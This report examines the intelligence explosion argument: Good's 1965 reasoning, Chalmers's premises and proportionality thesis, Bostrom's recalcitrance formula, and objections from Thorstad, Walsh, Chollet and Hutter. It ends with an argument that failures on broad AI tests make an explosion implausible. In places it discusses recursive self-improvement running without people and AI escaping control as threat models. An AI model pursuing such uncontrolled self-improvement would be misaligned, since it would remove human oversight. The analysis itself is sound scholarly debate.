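# The intelligence explosion argument and what testing AI task by task shows about it

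## What an intelligence explosion is, and what it means to test general intelligence

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rapid rise in machine intelligence to far above the human level, driven by artificial intelligence (AI) systems that design better AI systems. According to *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early writing on the subject (Muehlhauser, 2012), Alan Turing thought in 1951 that once machines had begun to think, they would probably soon outstrip people. The statistician I. J. Good described the mechanism of machines designing better machines in 1959, and named it an "intelligence explosion" in 1965.

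### Good's argument

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good reasoned that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines". Good argued that an intelligence explosion would then unquestionably occur and human intellect would fall far behind. Good added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

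Good did not have to show that the machine could design machines well, because the definition already includes that. The definition leaves open how much better the next machine would be and how long it would take to build. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that repetition is only implicit in the passage. For an explosion rather than a single improvement, one AI system has to build a second, the second has to build a third, and each has to be better than its predecessor at AI research as well as at other things.

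Good also had to explain how to get from a machine of ordinary human ability to one far beyond it. Some people at the time saw no point in building a machine as intelligent as a person, since it was cheaper to produce human brains by having children. Good replied that if anyone could build such a machine, spending twice as much would fairly probably produce an ultraintelligent one. This is a guess about costs that nothing in the two-step argument supports.

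### Three claims inside one phrase

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI helps build more capable AI, which in turn helps build its successor. Ord uses the term very broadly. It applies even if people still do almost all of the work, whether the AI rewrites its own files or helps make an entirely new system, and whether the gains explode, multiply the speed of progress by some amount, or fizzle out. In this sense, recursive self-improvement has already begun in a small way. Ord's examples include AI that found better methods for training neural networks in 2016 and a more efficient way to multiply matrices in 2022. The fact that a company is engaged in recursive self-improvement is therefore only weak evidence about whether an explosion is coming.

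An intelligence explosion requires three things to be true:

- AI can help to improve AI.
- The improvements feed on each other, so that progress accelerates.
- The process ends far above human ability.

People often assert all three together. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers and gave them a definition in which AI develops more advanced AI, each round is faster and better than the last, capabilities grow exponentially, and past some point the process no longer needs people. A researcher could easily accept the first part, that AI develops more advanced AI, and doubt the rest. The interviews were long and open-ended, so participants could discuss the parts separately.

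The claim about acceleration is the one that most needs an exact statement. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, supplies one for the case where the stock of computers and the number of human researchers both stay fixed, so that any speeding up has to come from the software. Let A be the level of AI technology and g its proportional growth rate. There is an explosion if

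lim inf (as A → ∞) of d ln g / d ln A > 0.

The condition is that, once the technology is advanced enough, every further 1% increase in A raises its growth rate, g, by at least some fixed percentage. Suppose that AI tools double the pace of research, so that A grows by 60% a year instead of 30%, and that the rate then stays at 60%. AI has greatly helped to improve AI, but the condition fails because g has stopped rising. Ordinary exponential growth also fails the condition, since g is constant, although "exponential growth" is the phrase that Field and colleagues put to their interviewees.

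Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, instead define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. A burst that packed ten years of progress into six months and then stopped would meet their definition but not Tadepalli's. Tadepalli's condition would be satisfied by an acceleration that never let up but took a century to become noticeable, though hardly anybody would call that an explosion. Some disagreements over whether an explosion is likely are partly disagreements about what the term means.

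Neither definition specifies where the process ends. Every real growth process meets a limit, and knowing that progress is accelerating does not tell us how high that limit is. AI research could speed up sharply and then level off a little above the best human researchers. Steady progress might also eventually take machines far past human ability, but without acceleration it would not be an explosion. Ord points out that in many recent models, A represents computational efficiency, meaning how much AI labour a given stock of computers can supply. Rapid growth in A then yields more workers of the same ability. Ord calls this an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, and says that an actual intelligence explosion has yet to be modelled. Ord also regards the efficiency models as something of a lower bound, because the AI workers could spend part of their effort on becoming more intelligent.

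### A conditional claim and a forecast

Good's 1965 chapter makes two different assertions. The passage about the ultraintelligent machine is conditional, saying that if such a machine existed, an explosion would follow. The conclusions, which Good presented as personal opinion, add a forecast that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century and that it would set off the explosion. Good was nearly certain of the conditional but only moderately confident of the forecast. The century ended without an ultraintelligent machine, so the forecast failed, at least as to its date, but that is not evidence for or against the conditional.

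Good argued for the conditional from concepts, and the philosopher David Chalmers later did the same with more explicit premises. The forecast, however, needs evidence about what real systems can do, how quickly they are improving, and how much harder each improvement is to find than the one before. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey that sets out both arguments, also treats whether actual AI research is on the path they describe as a separate question.

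The two are not perfectly separate. Whether an explosion would follow depends on how hard it is to improve an already very capable machine, which is a fact about the world that no definition can settle. Good overlooks this when he says an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Anyone who argues for the conditional from concepts has to assume something about how hard further improvement is, and someone eventually has to check that assumption.

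Still, the distinction between the conditional and the forecast helps in judging objections. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) objects that the hypothesis has gone sixty years without empirical validation, and that even where AI systems improve through self-play or simulated evolution, people still define what the systems search over and what counts as success. The sixty years without validation are not evidence against the conditional, because nobody has built an ultraintelligent machine and found that no explosion followed. They have some force against the forecast as a description of how things stood in December 2025, though a feedback loop that had not started by then could start later.

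Recent writers have also changed the argument's condition. Good's condition was a machine that surpasses people at everything, which would include designing machines. Field and colleagues place the critical milestone at the point where AI can do the work of today's AI researchers. This is a narrower requirement, because a system might conceivably have that skill while lacking many others. Whether AI research can in practice be separated from the rest of human ability is an open factual question, and the answer greatly affects what people can conclude from tests of general intelligence.

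### General intelligence and how people test for it

General intelligence is the ability to perform well, or to learn to perform well, across a wide range of tasks. People disagree about which of these abilities defines it.

Some definitions of general intelligence are based on performance. Researchers at Google DeepMind define artificial general intelligence as broad generality together with performance at or above human levels, a definition that *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) quotes and rejects. Anyone can check whether a system meets such a definition, at least in principle, by listing tasks and measuring the results. But the list has no natural end, as *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) objects, and a large enough collection of narrow skills could come close to meeting the definition without being what anyone meant by general intelligence.

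The other view defines intelligence by the ability to learn. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet defined a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over some scope of tasks, taking into account its built-in knowledge, its experience and how far the new tasks differ from those it has met before. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI series of tests, has adopted this definition and counts a system as generally intelligent when it learns as efficiently as humans do. Chollet argues that developers with unlimited training data can make a system skilled at almost anything, so skill alone doesn't show intelligence. A program trained on a million chess games may score the same as a person who plays decently after an afternoon, and on his view the score hides how efficiently each of them learned. *AI Must Embrace Specialization* objects that Chollet calls even human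 cognition general only in a limited sense, which is hard to reconcile with using it as the standard of generality.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Most benchmarks cover one kind of ability. A broad test combines tasks from many domains to judge whether a system is generally intelligent. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed design for one. It divides cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. Testers would give a system many tasks for each faculty, keeping the tasks private so that the system could not have seen them in training. They would give the same tasks under the same conditions to a representative sample of adults with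 at least an upper secondary education. The result would be a profile showing what share of these adults the system outperforms in each faculty.

Burnell and colleagues think that a system with a significant weakness in even one faculty will probably be unable to do some real-world tasks that most people can do. They do not say which tasks, and they allow that some aspects of human cognition may not matter for artificial systems.

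The same system can count as generally intelligent under one definition and not under another. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to check the claim that current systems already have general intelligence because they beat a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Tested against several families of definition, the claim held only under a performance-based one. It failed under learning efficiency and under a psychometric definition, which borrows its categories from the study of human mental abilities. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did the scoring alone, so the tally should not carry much weight. The psychometric result is still informative, because that definition also looks at performance but requires it across the whole range of human abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) applied such a test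 and found AI systems narrower than well-educated people overall but far ahead of them on some specific tasks. Measurement alone cannot settle whether this uneven profile counts as general intelligence, because someone has to decide whether brilliance at mathematics can make up for a poor long-term memory.

A benchmark may also not measure what its name suggests. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared the results of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. One of them, BBQ, is meant to measure bias, but the ranking of models by their accuracy on it resembled their ranking on reasoning benchmarks more than their ranking on other tests of bias. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of research on such problems, reports that critics find them especially troublesome in benchmarks presented as measuring general capabilities. A model's score, whether high or low, may therefore not show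 whether it has the ability being tested.

The failed-task argument, as this report calls it, uses tests of this kind to argue that an intelligence explosion is implausible in practice, whatever the idea's merits in philosophy. The reasoning is that AI systems lack general intelligence because they fail parts of a broad test, and that they cannot drive an intelligence explosion without it.

It is directed at the forecast, and someone who accepts it can still accept Good's whole conditional. Several kinds of evidence bear on the dispute. Philosophers have examined the premises needed to get from a better designer to an intelligence explosion. Economists and others have built mathematical models of AI improving AI, some of which include tasks that resist automation. The history of research shows how much extra effort each further advance has taken. Researchers run controlled tests of AI systems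 on many kinds of task, and on AI research in particular. The companies that build the systems publish figures on how much of their own research AI now does, though Chan and colleagues find that reporting incomplete and uneven. Much of the data that would settle the dispute exists only inside those companies.

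## The philosophical argument for an intelligence explosion

Good's argument is two sentences long, which makes it hard for a critic to identify the step that is wrong. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) divides it into separate premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. "Singularity" is another name for an intelligence explosion, although some writers use the word only for growth that becomes infinite in a finite time.

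### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. A system at the first level, AI, is at least as intelligent as an average person. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. AI++ is further beyond that person than that person is beyond a mouse. The premises are:

1. People will build AI before long.
2. Once there is AI, AI+ will follow soon.
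3. Once there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon" means within decades. Each premise also applies only if there are no defeaters. A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban, or a loss of interest.

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument in New York before the article appeared, and objected that this condition reduces the argument to the claim that something is true unless something proves it false. The published article defines a defeater more narrowly, as something that stops machines from using a capacity they have. If improvement becomes too hard just above the human level, the machines lack the capacity, and the third premise is false. But Chalmers admits in a footnote that a shortage of resources could count either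 as a defeater or as a lack of capacity. This concession is important because a shortage of chips or electricity is an obvious way for a real feedback loop to stall. If shortages count as defeaters, the conclusion could be true even if no explosion ever happens.

Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it in detail, and that a simulation which reproduces human behaviour is AI. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it faster. The second argument is weaker, because any species that asks how hard it is for intelligence to evolve must live on a planet where it did evolve, even if that happens almost nowhere. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, a response to 26 commentaries, Chalmers (2012) took this point from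 Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom and gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role.

The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because getting better at conceiving children does not make them more intelligent. Copying a brain in software is not obviously extendible either, since a more accurate copy is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning is a better candidate, because people who have trained a human-level system can probably improve the learning algorithm or extend the training.

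The third premise introduces the explosion. Call the first AI+ system AI₁ and its creator AI₀, and let δ be the difference in intelligence between them. Suppose each system from AI₁ onward can build another that is better than itself by at least δ, so that AI₁ builds AI₂, AI₂ builds AI₃, and so on. Enough steps of a fixed size will cover any distance, so the series eventually reaches AI++. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that the steps might shrink exponentially, in which case the series would approach a limit. Chalmers replied that the definitions exclude this, because a system counts as the next in the series only if it is better by at least δ. He is right about the definitions, but someone still has to show that there is always a next system.

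Chalmers's reason for thinking so is the proportionality thesis, which is that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th is over 100 times as intelligent as the starting system. Chalmers's example of how the thesis might fail is a series in which the gains are 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. No generation in that series is more than 22% more intelligent than the starting system. Both series start with a 10% gain, so nobody could tell which one they were in by looking at the first improved machine.

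Even the favourable series might not be an explosion. A steady gain of 10% per generation is ordinary exponential growth if the generation time, the time one round of the loop takes, stays the same. At one generation a year, the hundredfold gain would take 49 years. Chalmers therefore adds the premise that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than the brain and so will do their design work faster.

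The economist Robin Hanson thought Chalmers's conclusion too weak to be significant, because IQ scores already rise by about three points a decade and culture develops too, so ordinary growth would eventually reach AI++. Chalmers answered that the rise in scores would add only about 90 points in 300 years. That is a fair answer, but it means the argument's significance depends on how fast intelligence grows, which the proportionality thesis does not cover.

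### Doing without a definition of intelligence

So far the argument has assumed that intelligence is a single quantity and that someone could measure it in people and machines alike. Chalmers restates it without that assumption, using an unspecified capacity G. For any system x, G(x) is the amount of this capacity that x has, and G′(x) is the highest level of G in any system that x is able to create. G is self-amplifying, starting from us, if two conditions hold:

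- We can create a system with more G than we have ourselves.
- Among the systems that descend from us through ever-higher levels of G, a system with more G than another also has a G′ that is higher by at least the same proportion.

Suppose we build a system with 1.1 times our own G. By the second condition, the best system it can build has at least 1.1 times the G of the best system we can build, and so at least 1.1 times its own. The same reasoning applies to its successor.

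People will care about G only if it brings other abilities with it. Chalmers therefore adds a second capacity, H, that they do care about and that always rises when G increases enough. He gives programming ability as an example of G and some specific kind of reasoning as an example of H.

Pigliucci complained that the talk left G unspecified, along with the abilities linked to it and the mathematical function linking them. The article partly answers this complaint by stating exact conditions that G would have to meet for the argument to work and proposing programming ability as a candidate. But Chalmers offers little support for the claim that programming ability meets those conditions beyond remarking that it is "not unreasonable" to think so.

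The restatement also no longer requires a machine to have general intelligence. Chalmers notes that the process could in principle begin with a system far less intelligent overall than a human, provided it could improve itself or design better systems. He adds that humans are the clearest example of a system with this ability and that it is not obvious that any less intelligent system has it.

The breadth of the explosion depends on H. A machine might become vastly better at programming without getting better at biology or politics, which would be a much narrower event than the one Good described. Chalmers calls this a correlation obstacle and treats its size as an open question. His best answer is that the programming machine need not understand biology if it can build another system that does.

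### The evidence for the proportionality thesis

Chalmers supports the thesis mainly by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He suggests that their design abilities differ by a relatively small amount, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance. If small differences between designers lead to large differences between their designs, the gains should grow from one generation to the next.

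The philosopher David Thorstad objects to this on two grounds in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). The first is that the comparison covers only a single moment at the very beginning of computing, which favours the argument because nobody had yet made the easy discoveries. A sceptic can accept that returns were high then and still expect them to fall, as Thorstad argues they have in other fields of research.

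The second objection is that Chalmers conflates intelligence with the ability to design intelligent systems. Many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer. If so, the two do not rise together even among people.

The first objection has a partial answer. Thorstad denies that the thesis will hold through long processes of self-improvement, but Chalmers does not need it to hold forever and allows it to be restricted to one type of system and a limited number of generations, perhaps 100. Still, improvements could become harder to find over dozens of generations, and one example from the 1930s and 1940s does not show what would happen by the fortieth generation.

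Chalmers could try to avoid the second objection by replacing intelligence with design ability throughout, as the version with G allows. Thorstad anticipates this and replies that the argument would then need better designers to produce better designers, but Turing's machines could not design anything. It is also unclear why the gap between Turing and an average person should count as small, since the computer is good evidence that it was large. These problems seem decisive against the example, though the thesis could still be true for other reasons.

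Chalmers's other considerations make it likely that much more intelligent systems are possible. He argues that it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to the highest possible intelligence. Minds can also differ in enormously many ways, and designers can leap to a promising design without passing through every intermediate one. These considerations do not show that each system can build a more intelligent one without the gains shrinking from step to step. In 2012, Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of his commentators had focused on the proportionality thesis, and he thought the success of the whole argument might depend largely on it.

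The argument also requires a scale of intelligence, since "10% more intelligent" means nothing without one. Chalmers concedes that if the argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version, perhaps a logarithmic one. He therefore limits it to measures that agree well enough with intuition. Intuition is enough to rank a mouse below a person, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether one machine is 10% or 5% more intelligent than another, and the argument depends on such differences.

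### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom, in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, put the question of returns into a formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. The formula is therefore true by definition, like "speed equals distance divided by time", but people can dispute how the two quantities will change as the system improves.

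Bostrom expects optimization power to rise because the system helps to improve itself. If recalcitrance stays constant and optimization power rises in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows exponentially. Thorstad explains that Bostrom gets even faster growth by assuming that recalcitrance is inversely proportional to intelligence. In that model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher within 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18 months.

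A short calculation gives the same figures. Suppose that human effort alone would double the system's intelligence, I, every 18 months, and let I = 1 when the system's own contribution has grown to equal the human one. From then on, growth is proportional to I × (1 + I), rather than to I as it would be with human effort alone. The system's intelligence then passes every finite value within 18 months, the time human effort alone would take to double it once.

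No physical system can do this, as Bostrom recognises. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a defence of the book from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes his warning that the equations are "intended for illustration only". Bostrom also expected the assumptions to fail as the system approached physical limits, if not earlier. The striking numbers follow from an assumption about recalcitrance, so the case for an explosion depends on the reasons for making that assumption.

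Thorstad finds those reasons weak. Three describe ordinary improvements. Engineers could refine the first software copy of a brain, a system could learn from much more text, and it could run on better hardware. Thorstad accepts that these may well happen but sees no reason to expect them to produce superintelligence. Humanity already has everything in the Library of Congress, for example, and that has helped it only to a limited extent. Two more reasons are that a single software insight might be enough, or that a system's general reasoning might become good enough to work on its own design. Thorstad thinks these merely restate what needs proving.

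To support the claim that recalcitrance falls, Bostrom cites the historical doubling of computing power roughly every 18 months, and supposes that it took roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that doubling computing power does not double intelligence, and that chip research needed far more effort as time went on, which would make recalcitrance rise.

A defender of Bostrom's conclusion could assume that recalcitrance is constant rather than falling. Growth would then be exponential, but whether it was fast enough to support the conclusion would depend on the rate, which the formula does not determine. By Thorstad's figures, intelligence growing at 2% a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, while intelligence that doubled every two years would take 20.

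### Skill at a task and skill at improving

The computer scientist Toby Walsh accepts that machines will surpass people, and in 2016 he expected this within 30 or 40 years. But in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) thinks an intelligence explosion is improbable, partly because proponents of the argument confuse the ability to do a task with the ability to get better at doing it. A system that learns to recognise speech does not learn how to improve the algorithm it learned with. Walsh observed that people had worked out every improvement to deep learning, which had advanced dramatically by 2016. People have the same limitation, since they can get better at a particular task much more easily than they can get better at learning in general.

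Walsh applies the distinction between doing a task and improving at it to Chalmers's prediction that "we will be able to improve the learning algorithm" soon after building a human-level AI. That prediction supports the second premise, where the people who built the system are still the ones improving it. Walsh's doubt that they will find this easy is reasonable, but the distinction applies to the third premise, where the machines have to do the designing, and not to the second.

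The obvious reply is that designing AI is itself a task. Yampolskiy (2017) argues in *The Singularity May Be Near* that a superintelligent system would by definition be better than people in every domain, including AI research, and so would improve its successor if improvement is possible at all. Like Good, Yampolskiy derives the disputed ability from a definition. He admits that the possibility of improvement is speculative, and calls Walsh's objection probably the strongest against an intelligence explosion.

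Chalmers's capacity G offers a better reply to Walsh's objection. If G is skill at improving AI, nobody is inferring that skill from a different one, so the two are not being confused. The remaining questions are factual ones about whether AI systems have this skill and whether it amplifies itself. Ord's examples of AI that has improved methods for training neural networks show that AI can have this skill, but not that the skill amplifies itself. Walsh's objection does succeed against anyone who infers an explosion from impressive results on unrelated tasks.

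Walsh also raises a version of the objection from shrinking gains. If each generation's improvement is half the size of the previous one, the system can keep improving forever without more than doubling its intelligence. Yampolskiy replies that shrinking gains need not have a limit, since the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on eventually exceeds any number. This is correct, but it gives little support to an intelligence explosion, because the sum needs more than 10⁴³ terms to reach 100. Unless the generations also became extremely short, the improvement would continue forever but be too slow to notice.

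### Chollet's objection from the environment

François Chollet, who wrote the definition of intelligence as efficient learning that ARC Prize adopted, argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is impossible because intelligence is always part of a larger system. He wrote that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, that children who grow up outside human society do not acquire language, and that people with exceptionally high IQs do not solve proportionally greater problems. In his view, most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in books, tools and institutions, and civilisation as a whole will build superhuman AI. If so, a better brain would improve only one part of a process that other parts would still limit.

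Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute now called MIRI, answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet had cited a theorem that no problem-solving method beats random chance across all possible problems, and concluded that general intelligence does not exist. Yudkowsky replied that most possible problems have no pattern, but the actual world is full of patterns, so one method can be far more general than another in the actual world. Humans can work on the Moon, where none of their ancestors lived, because past experience still helps predict what will happen there.

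Yudkowsky next replies that needing some experience is different from needing a lot. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, went from no experience to playing far better than the best humans in three days, even though those players had many recorded games and human teachers to learn from. Yudkowsky also notes that chimpanzees depend on their environment too, yet humans became much more intelligent than chimpanzees. On the point about people with high IQs, he argues that human brains are so alike that the differences between them reveal little about what a very different kind of mind could do.

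These replies are enough to refute the claim that an intelligence explosion is impossible. Chalmers had already given a shorter reply in 2012 to commentators who stressed embodiment and culture. He argued that if intelligence needs a body and a society, people can build AI with a body and put it among other intelligent systems.

However, the Go example supports Yudkowsky less than it seems to, because a Go player's whole environment fits inside a computer. A program can play millions of games at electronic speed and determine the winner of each. AlphaGo Zero could therefore speed up its environment along with its computation, while Chollet's objection is about cases where the environment can't be sped up. AI research is partly like Go, since most of its experiments run on computers, but an experiment that needs a month of computing time still takes a month however quickly the researcher thinks.

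Yudkowsky in effect allows for this. In the reply, he imagines AI researchers who think 1,000 times faster but still have to wait for experiments, and suggests that progress might speed up only 50 times. The number is a guess, but it shows that the two writers disagree about how much faster research would go, since Yudkowsky thinks human brains are a serious constraint on AI research and Chollet's essay denies that they ever were. In the AI Podcast episode *François Chollet*, Chollet called recursive self-improvement "absolutely a real thing" and said that it usually stops short of an explosion because improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. Neither writer has a way to calculate whether the speedup would be closer to 50 times, which would still be enormous, or to something modest like 1.5 times.

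Chollet also claimed that science progresses at a steady, linear pace even though scientists build on earlier results. Boaz Barak (2017), in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, shared Chollet's doubt that intelligence alone gives people much influence, but he thinks science has been accelerating because people use each advance to make more. For example, quantum physics helps people build better computers. Whether science has accelerated is a historical question that nobody can settle by analysing what intelligence is.

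### Faster thinking and greater intelligence

A speed explosion is a rapid increase in how fast machines think. Chalmers treats it as logically independent of an intelligence explosion but notes that the two reinforce each other. Suppose each machine needs two years of its own thinking time to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. The first successor arrives after two years, the second one year later, and the third six months after that. At this rate, infinitely many generations fit into four years.

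The computer scientist Marcus Hutter thinks people confuse the two kinds of explosion too easily. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, agrees with nearly all of Chalmers's analysis but observes that it avoids defining intelligence, which leaves unclear what it would mean for intelligence to explode. Hutter imagines a society of software minds living in a simulated world and asks what happens when it gets more computing power. If the extra power speeds up the minds and their world equally, the inhabitants notice nothing, and people outside see the same behaviour, but faster. If the power is used to run more minds, each one is as intelligent as before, although the larger society may invent more. This is close to Ord's distinction between a labour explosion and an intelligence explosion. If the power speeds up only the minds, they can think for longer about each thing they observe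 and should make better decisions, but there may be a limit to how much anyone can get out of a fixed amount of information.

Walsh gives a more everyday version of the argument, adapted from the writer Vernor Vinge, in which a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. Yampolskiy objects that nobody has tried giving a dog thousands of years of training. That is true, but it doesn't settle whether such a dog could learn to play.

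Hutter also considers a society whose computing power stays fixed, as in Tadepalli's definition. He judges an intelligence explosion implausible there, even with better algorithms, but does not derive this conclusion.

Intelligence might also have a maximum. Hutter and a co-author define it as the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments and score it between zero and one. A theoretical agent called AIXI, which no real computer could run, gets the maximum score. On this scale intelligence cannot grow without limit, just as nobody can play noughts and crosses better than perfectly. Chollet has since taken a similar view, which Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* quotes and disputes. Chollet compares raising intelligence to making a ball rounder, with less to gain the closer it gets to a sphere. But a maximum prevents an explosion only if people are already near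 it, which Hutter doubts but cannot rule out.

Chalmers replied that speed and numbers might be enough even if humans were close to the limit. A being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years would be far beyond us, whatever we called its advantage. This is a good reason not to insist on the distinction when the question is how much the world would change. But the example is awkward, because much of the Manhattan Project was building enormous plants to produce uranium and plutonium, and faster thinking would have only partly shortened that work.

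### What concepts alone can establish

A teacher in the audience at one of Chalmers's talks suggested a parody of Good's argument, which Chalmers repeats. In the parody, a superteacher is someone trained to surpass every existing teacher at all the activities of teaching. Training teachers is one of those activities, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would unquestionably be a "teaching explosion".

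The parody has the same form as Good's argument, but hardly anyone would expect its conclusion to come true. Chalmers suggests three reasons. It is doubtful that we can train a superteacher, a teacher who is 10% better does not necessarily produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the capacity of the human brain may limit what any teaching can achieve. These reasons depend on facts about teachers and brains. Whether AI differs from teaching is also a factual question, which the form of the argument cannot settle.

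The argument's form establishes a conditional. If people can give machines more of some capacity than they have themselves, if each gain in that capacity produces a proportional further gain for enough generations, and if nothing interferes, then machines will come to have far more of it than people do. A critic has to deny one of those conditions. A critic cannot refute the argument by objecting that the machines would not be conscious or that growth cannot be infinite, because it does not rely on consciousness or infinite growth.

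Conceptual arguments can also rebut supposed proofs that an explosion is impossible. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord argued that a machine can never create another in a more powerful class of computation, so ordinary AI could never lead to AI++. Chalmers pointed out that if people belong to the same class as ordinary computers, so do mice. That class would then include the whole range of intelligence from a mouse to Einstein, and it could extend just as far above Einstein. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes Walsh's objections as "far from conclusive", which is fair, since most of them identify ways an explosion could fail without showing that it would.

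Neither side can establish how likely an intelligence explosion is by conceptual argument alone. Chalmers thinks there is at least a presumption in favour of an explosion if nothing interferes. Thorstad thinks that such an extraordinary rate of growth deserves little credence until someone produces strong evidence for it. Because they start from different presumptions, more careful definitions will not resolve their disagreement. They might agree if they had an estimate of how much a better designer of AI improves the next system and for how many generations that continues.

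## The argument that failing a broad test makes an explosion implausible

Nobody seems to have published the failed-task argument as a whole. Writers who think AI lacks general intelligence seldom discuss the feedback loop, and writers who doubt the feedback loop usually argue from bottlenecks or shrinking returns. The version below combines claims that different people hold, or come close to holding:

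1. An intelligence explosion requires an AI system with general intelligence.
2. A system with general intelligence would do well on every part of a broad test.
3. Current AI systems fail parts of broad tests.
4. AI systems will go on failing them for as long as the question is of practical interest.
5. Therefore, an intelligence explosion is not a practical prospect.

Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* describes as common the belief that machines able to do any cognitive task at least as well as people will cause an explosion. Premise 1 resembles this belief but makes general intelligence necessary for an explosion rather than sufficient. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, holds something close to premise 2, that a generally intelligent system must cover the full range of problems people can solve. For premise 3, Zhan, Zhao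 and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence Test*, counted how many wrong answers AI systems gave before a right one. They concluded that AI could read handwritten digits unsupervised but was far from able to work unsupervised on more complex vision and language tasks. An online essay, *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, tends to support premise 4, arguing that general intelligence depends on basic research whose timing is hard to predict. Roitblat comes closest to the conclusion, arguing that models so dependent on people cannot be autonomous or escape control.

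Some arguments that general intelligence in machines is impossible do not depend on tests. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that computers can only run mathematical models, and that nobody can build an adequate model of anything as complex as a person in a changing environment. If they are right, the conclusion follows from premise 1 without any testing. They also review flaws in well-known benchmarks, which they say weaken the case for general intelligence in AI but do not show that it is impossible.

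One of their examples casts some doubt on premise 3. OpenAI audited 138 programming problems that a strong model had repeatedly failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. Some recorded failures were therefore caused by mistakes made by the people who wrote the test.

The argument is valid only if "general intelligence" means the same thing in premises 1 and 2. There are at least four ways to connect a failed task to the explosion, and each would prove a different conclusion.

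| Version | What a failure would show | What would follow if the version were sound |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | The system is not Good's ultraintelligent machine | Good's conditional does not yet apply to any real system |
| Missing capacity | The system lacks an underlying ability that all difficult work depends on | No system of that kind can drive the loop |
| Needed task | The system cannot do something that AI research requires | The loop cannot run without people until AI can do that task |
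| Narrow product | Progress in AI research does not carry over to the failed task | The loop may run, but its product will not be superhuman at everything |

### Good's definition and skill at AI research

A single failure is enough to show that a system is not Good's ultraintelligent machine, which has to surpass people at every intellectual activity. This proves very little, because hardly anybody claims that such a machine exists. Its absence also does not rule out an explosion, because Good's conditional makes the machine sufficient for one but not necessary. Concluding that there will be no explosion because there is no such machine is the fallacy of denying the antecedent.

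The usual reply is that the loop needs only skill at AI research. In a 2012 passage that Vinding quotes, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon already had the loop starting once people build an AI with "a better-than-human capacity for AI design", and Chalmers's capacity G allows the same starting point. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, gave the best-known version in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*: "We don't need to automate everything—just AI research."

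An AI researcher reads papers, thinks of ideas, writes code to test them, interprets the results and starts again, all on a computer. Aschenbrenner made this point in answer to people who cite robotics, or biology experiments that need a laboratory, as things AI will find hard. He thought AI research was fairly straightforward, and that some of the biggest advances of the previous decade were very simple. One was to add a layer's input to its output, so that the layer computes f(x) + x instead of f(x). He expected that current trends, if they continued, could take AI to the level of the best human researchers by the end of 2027.

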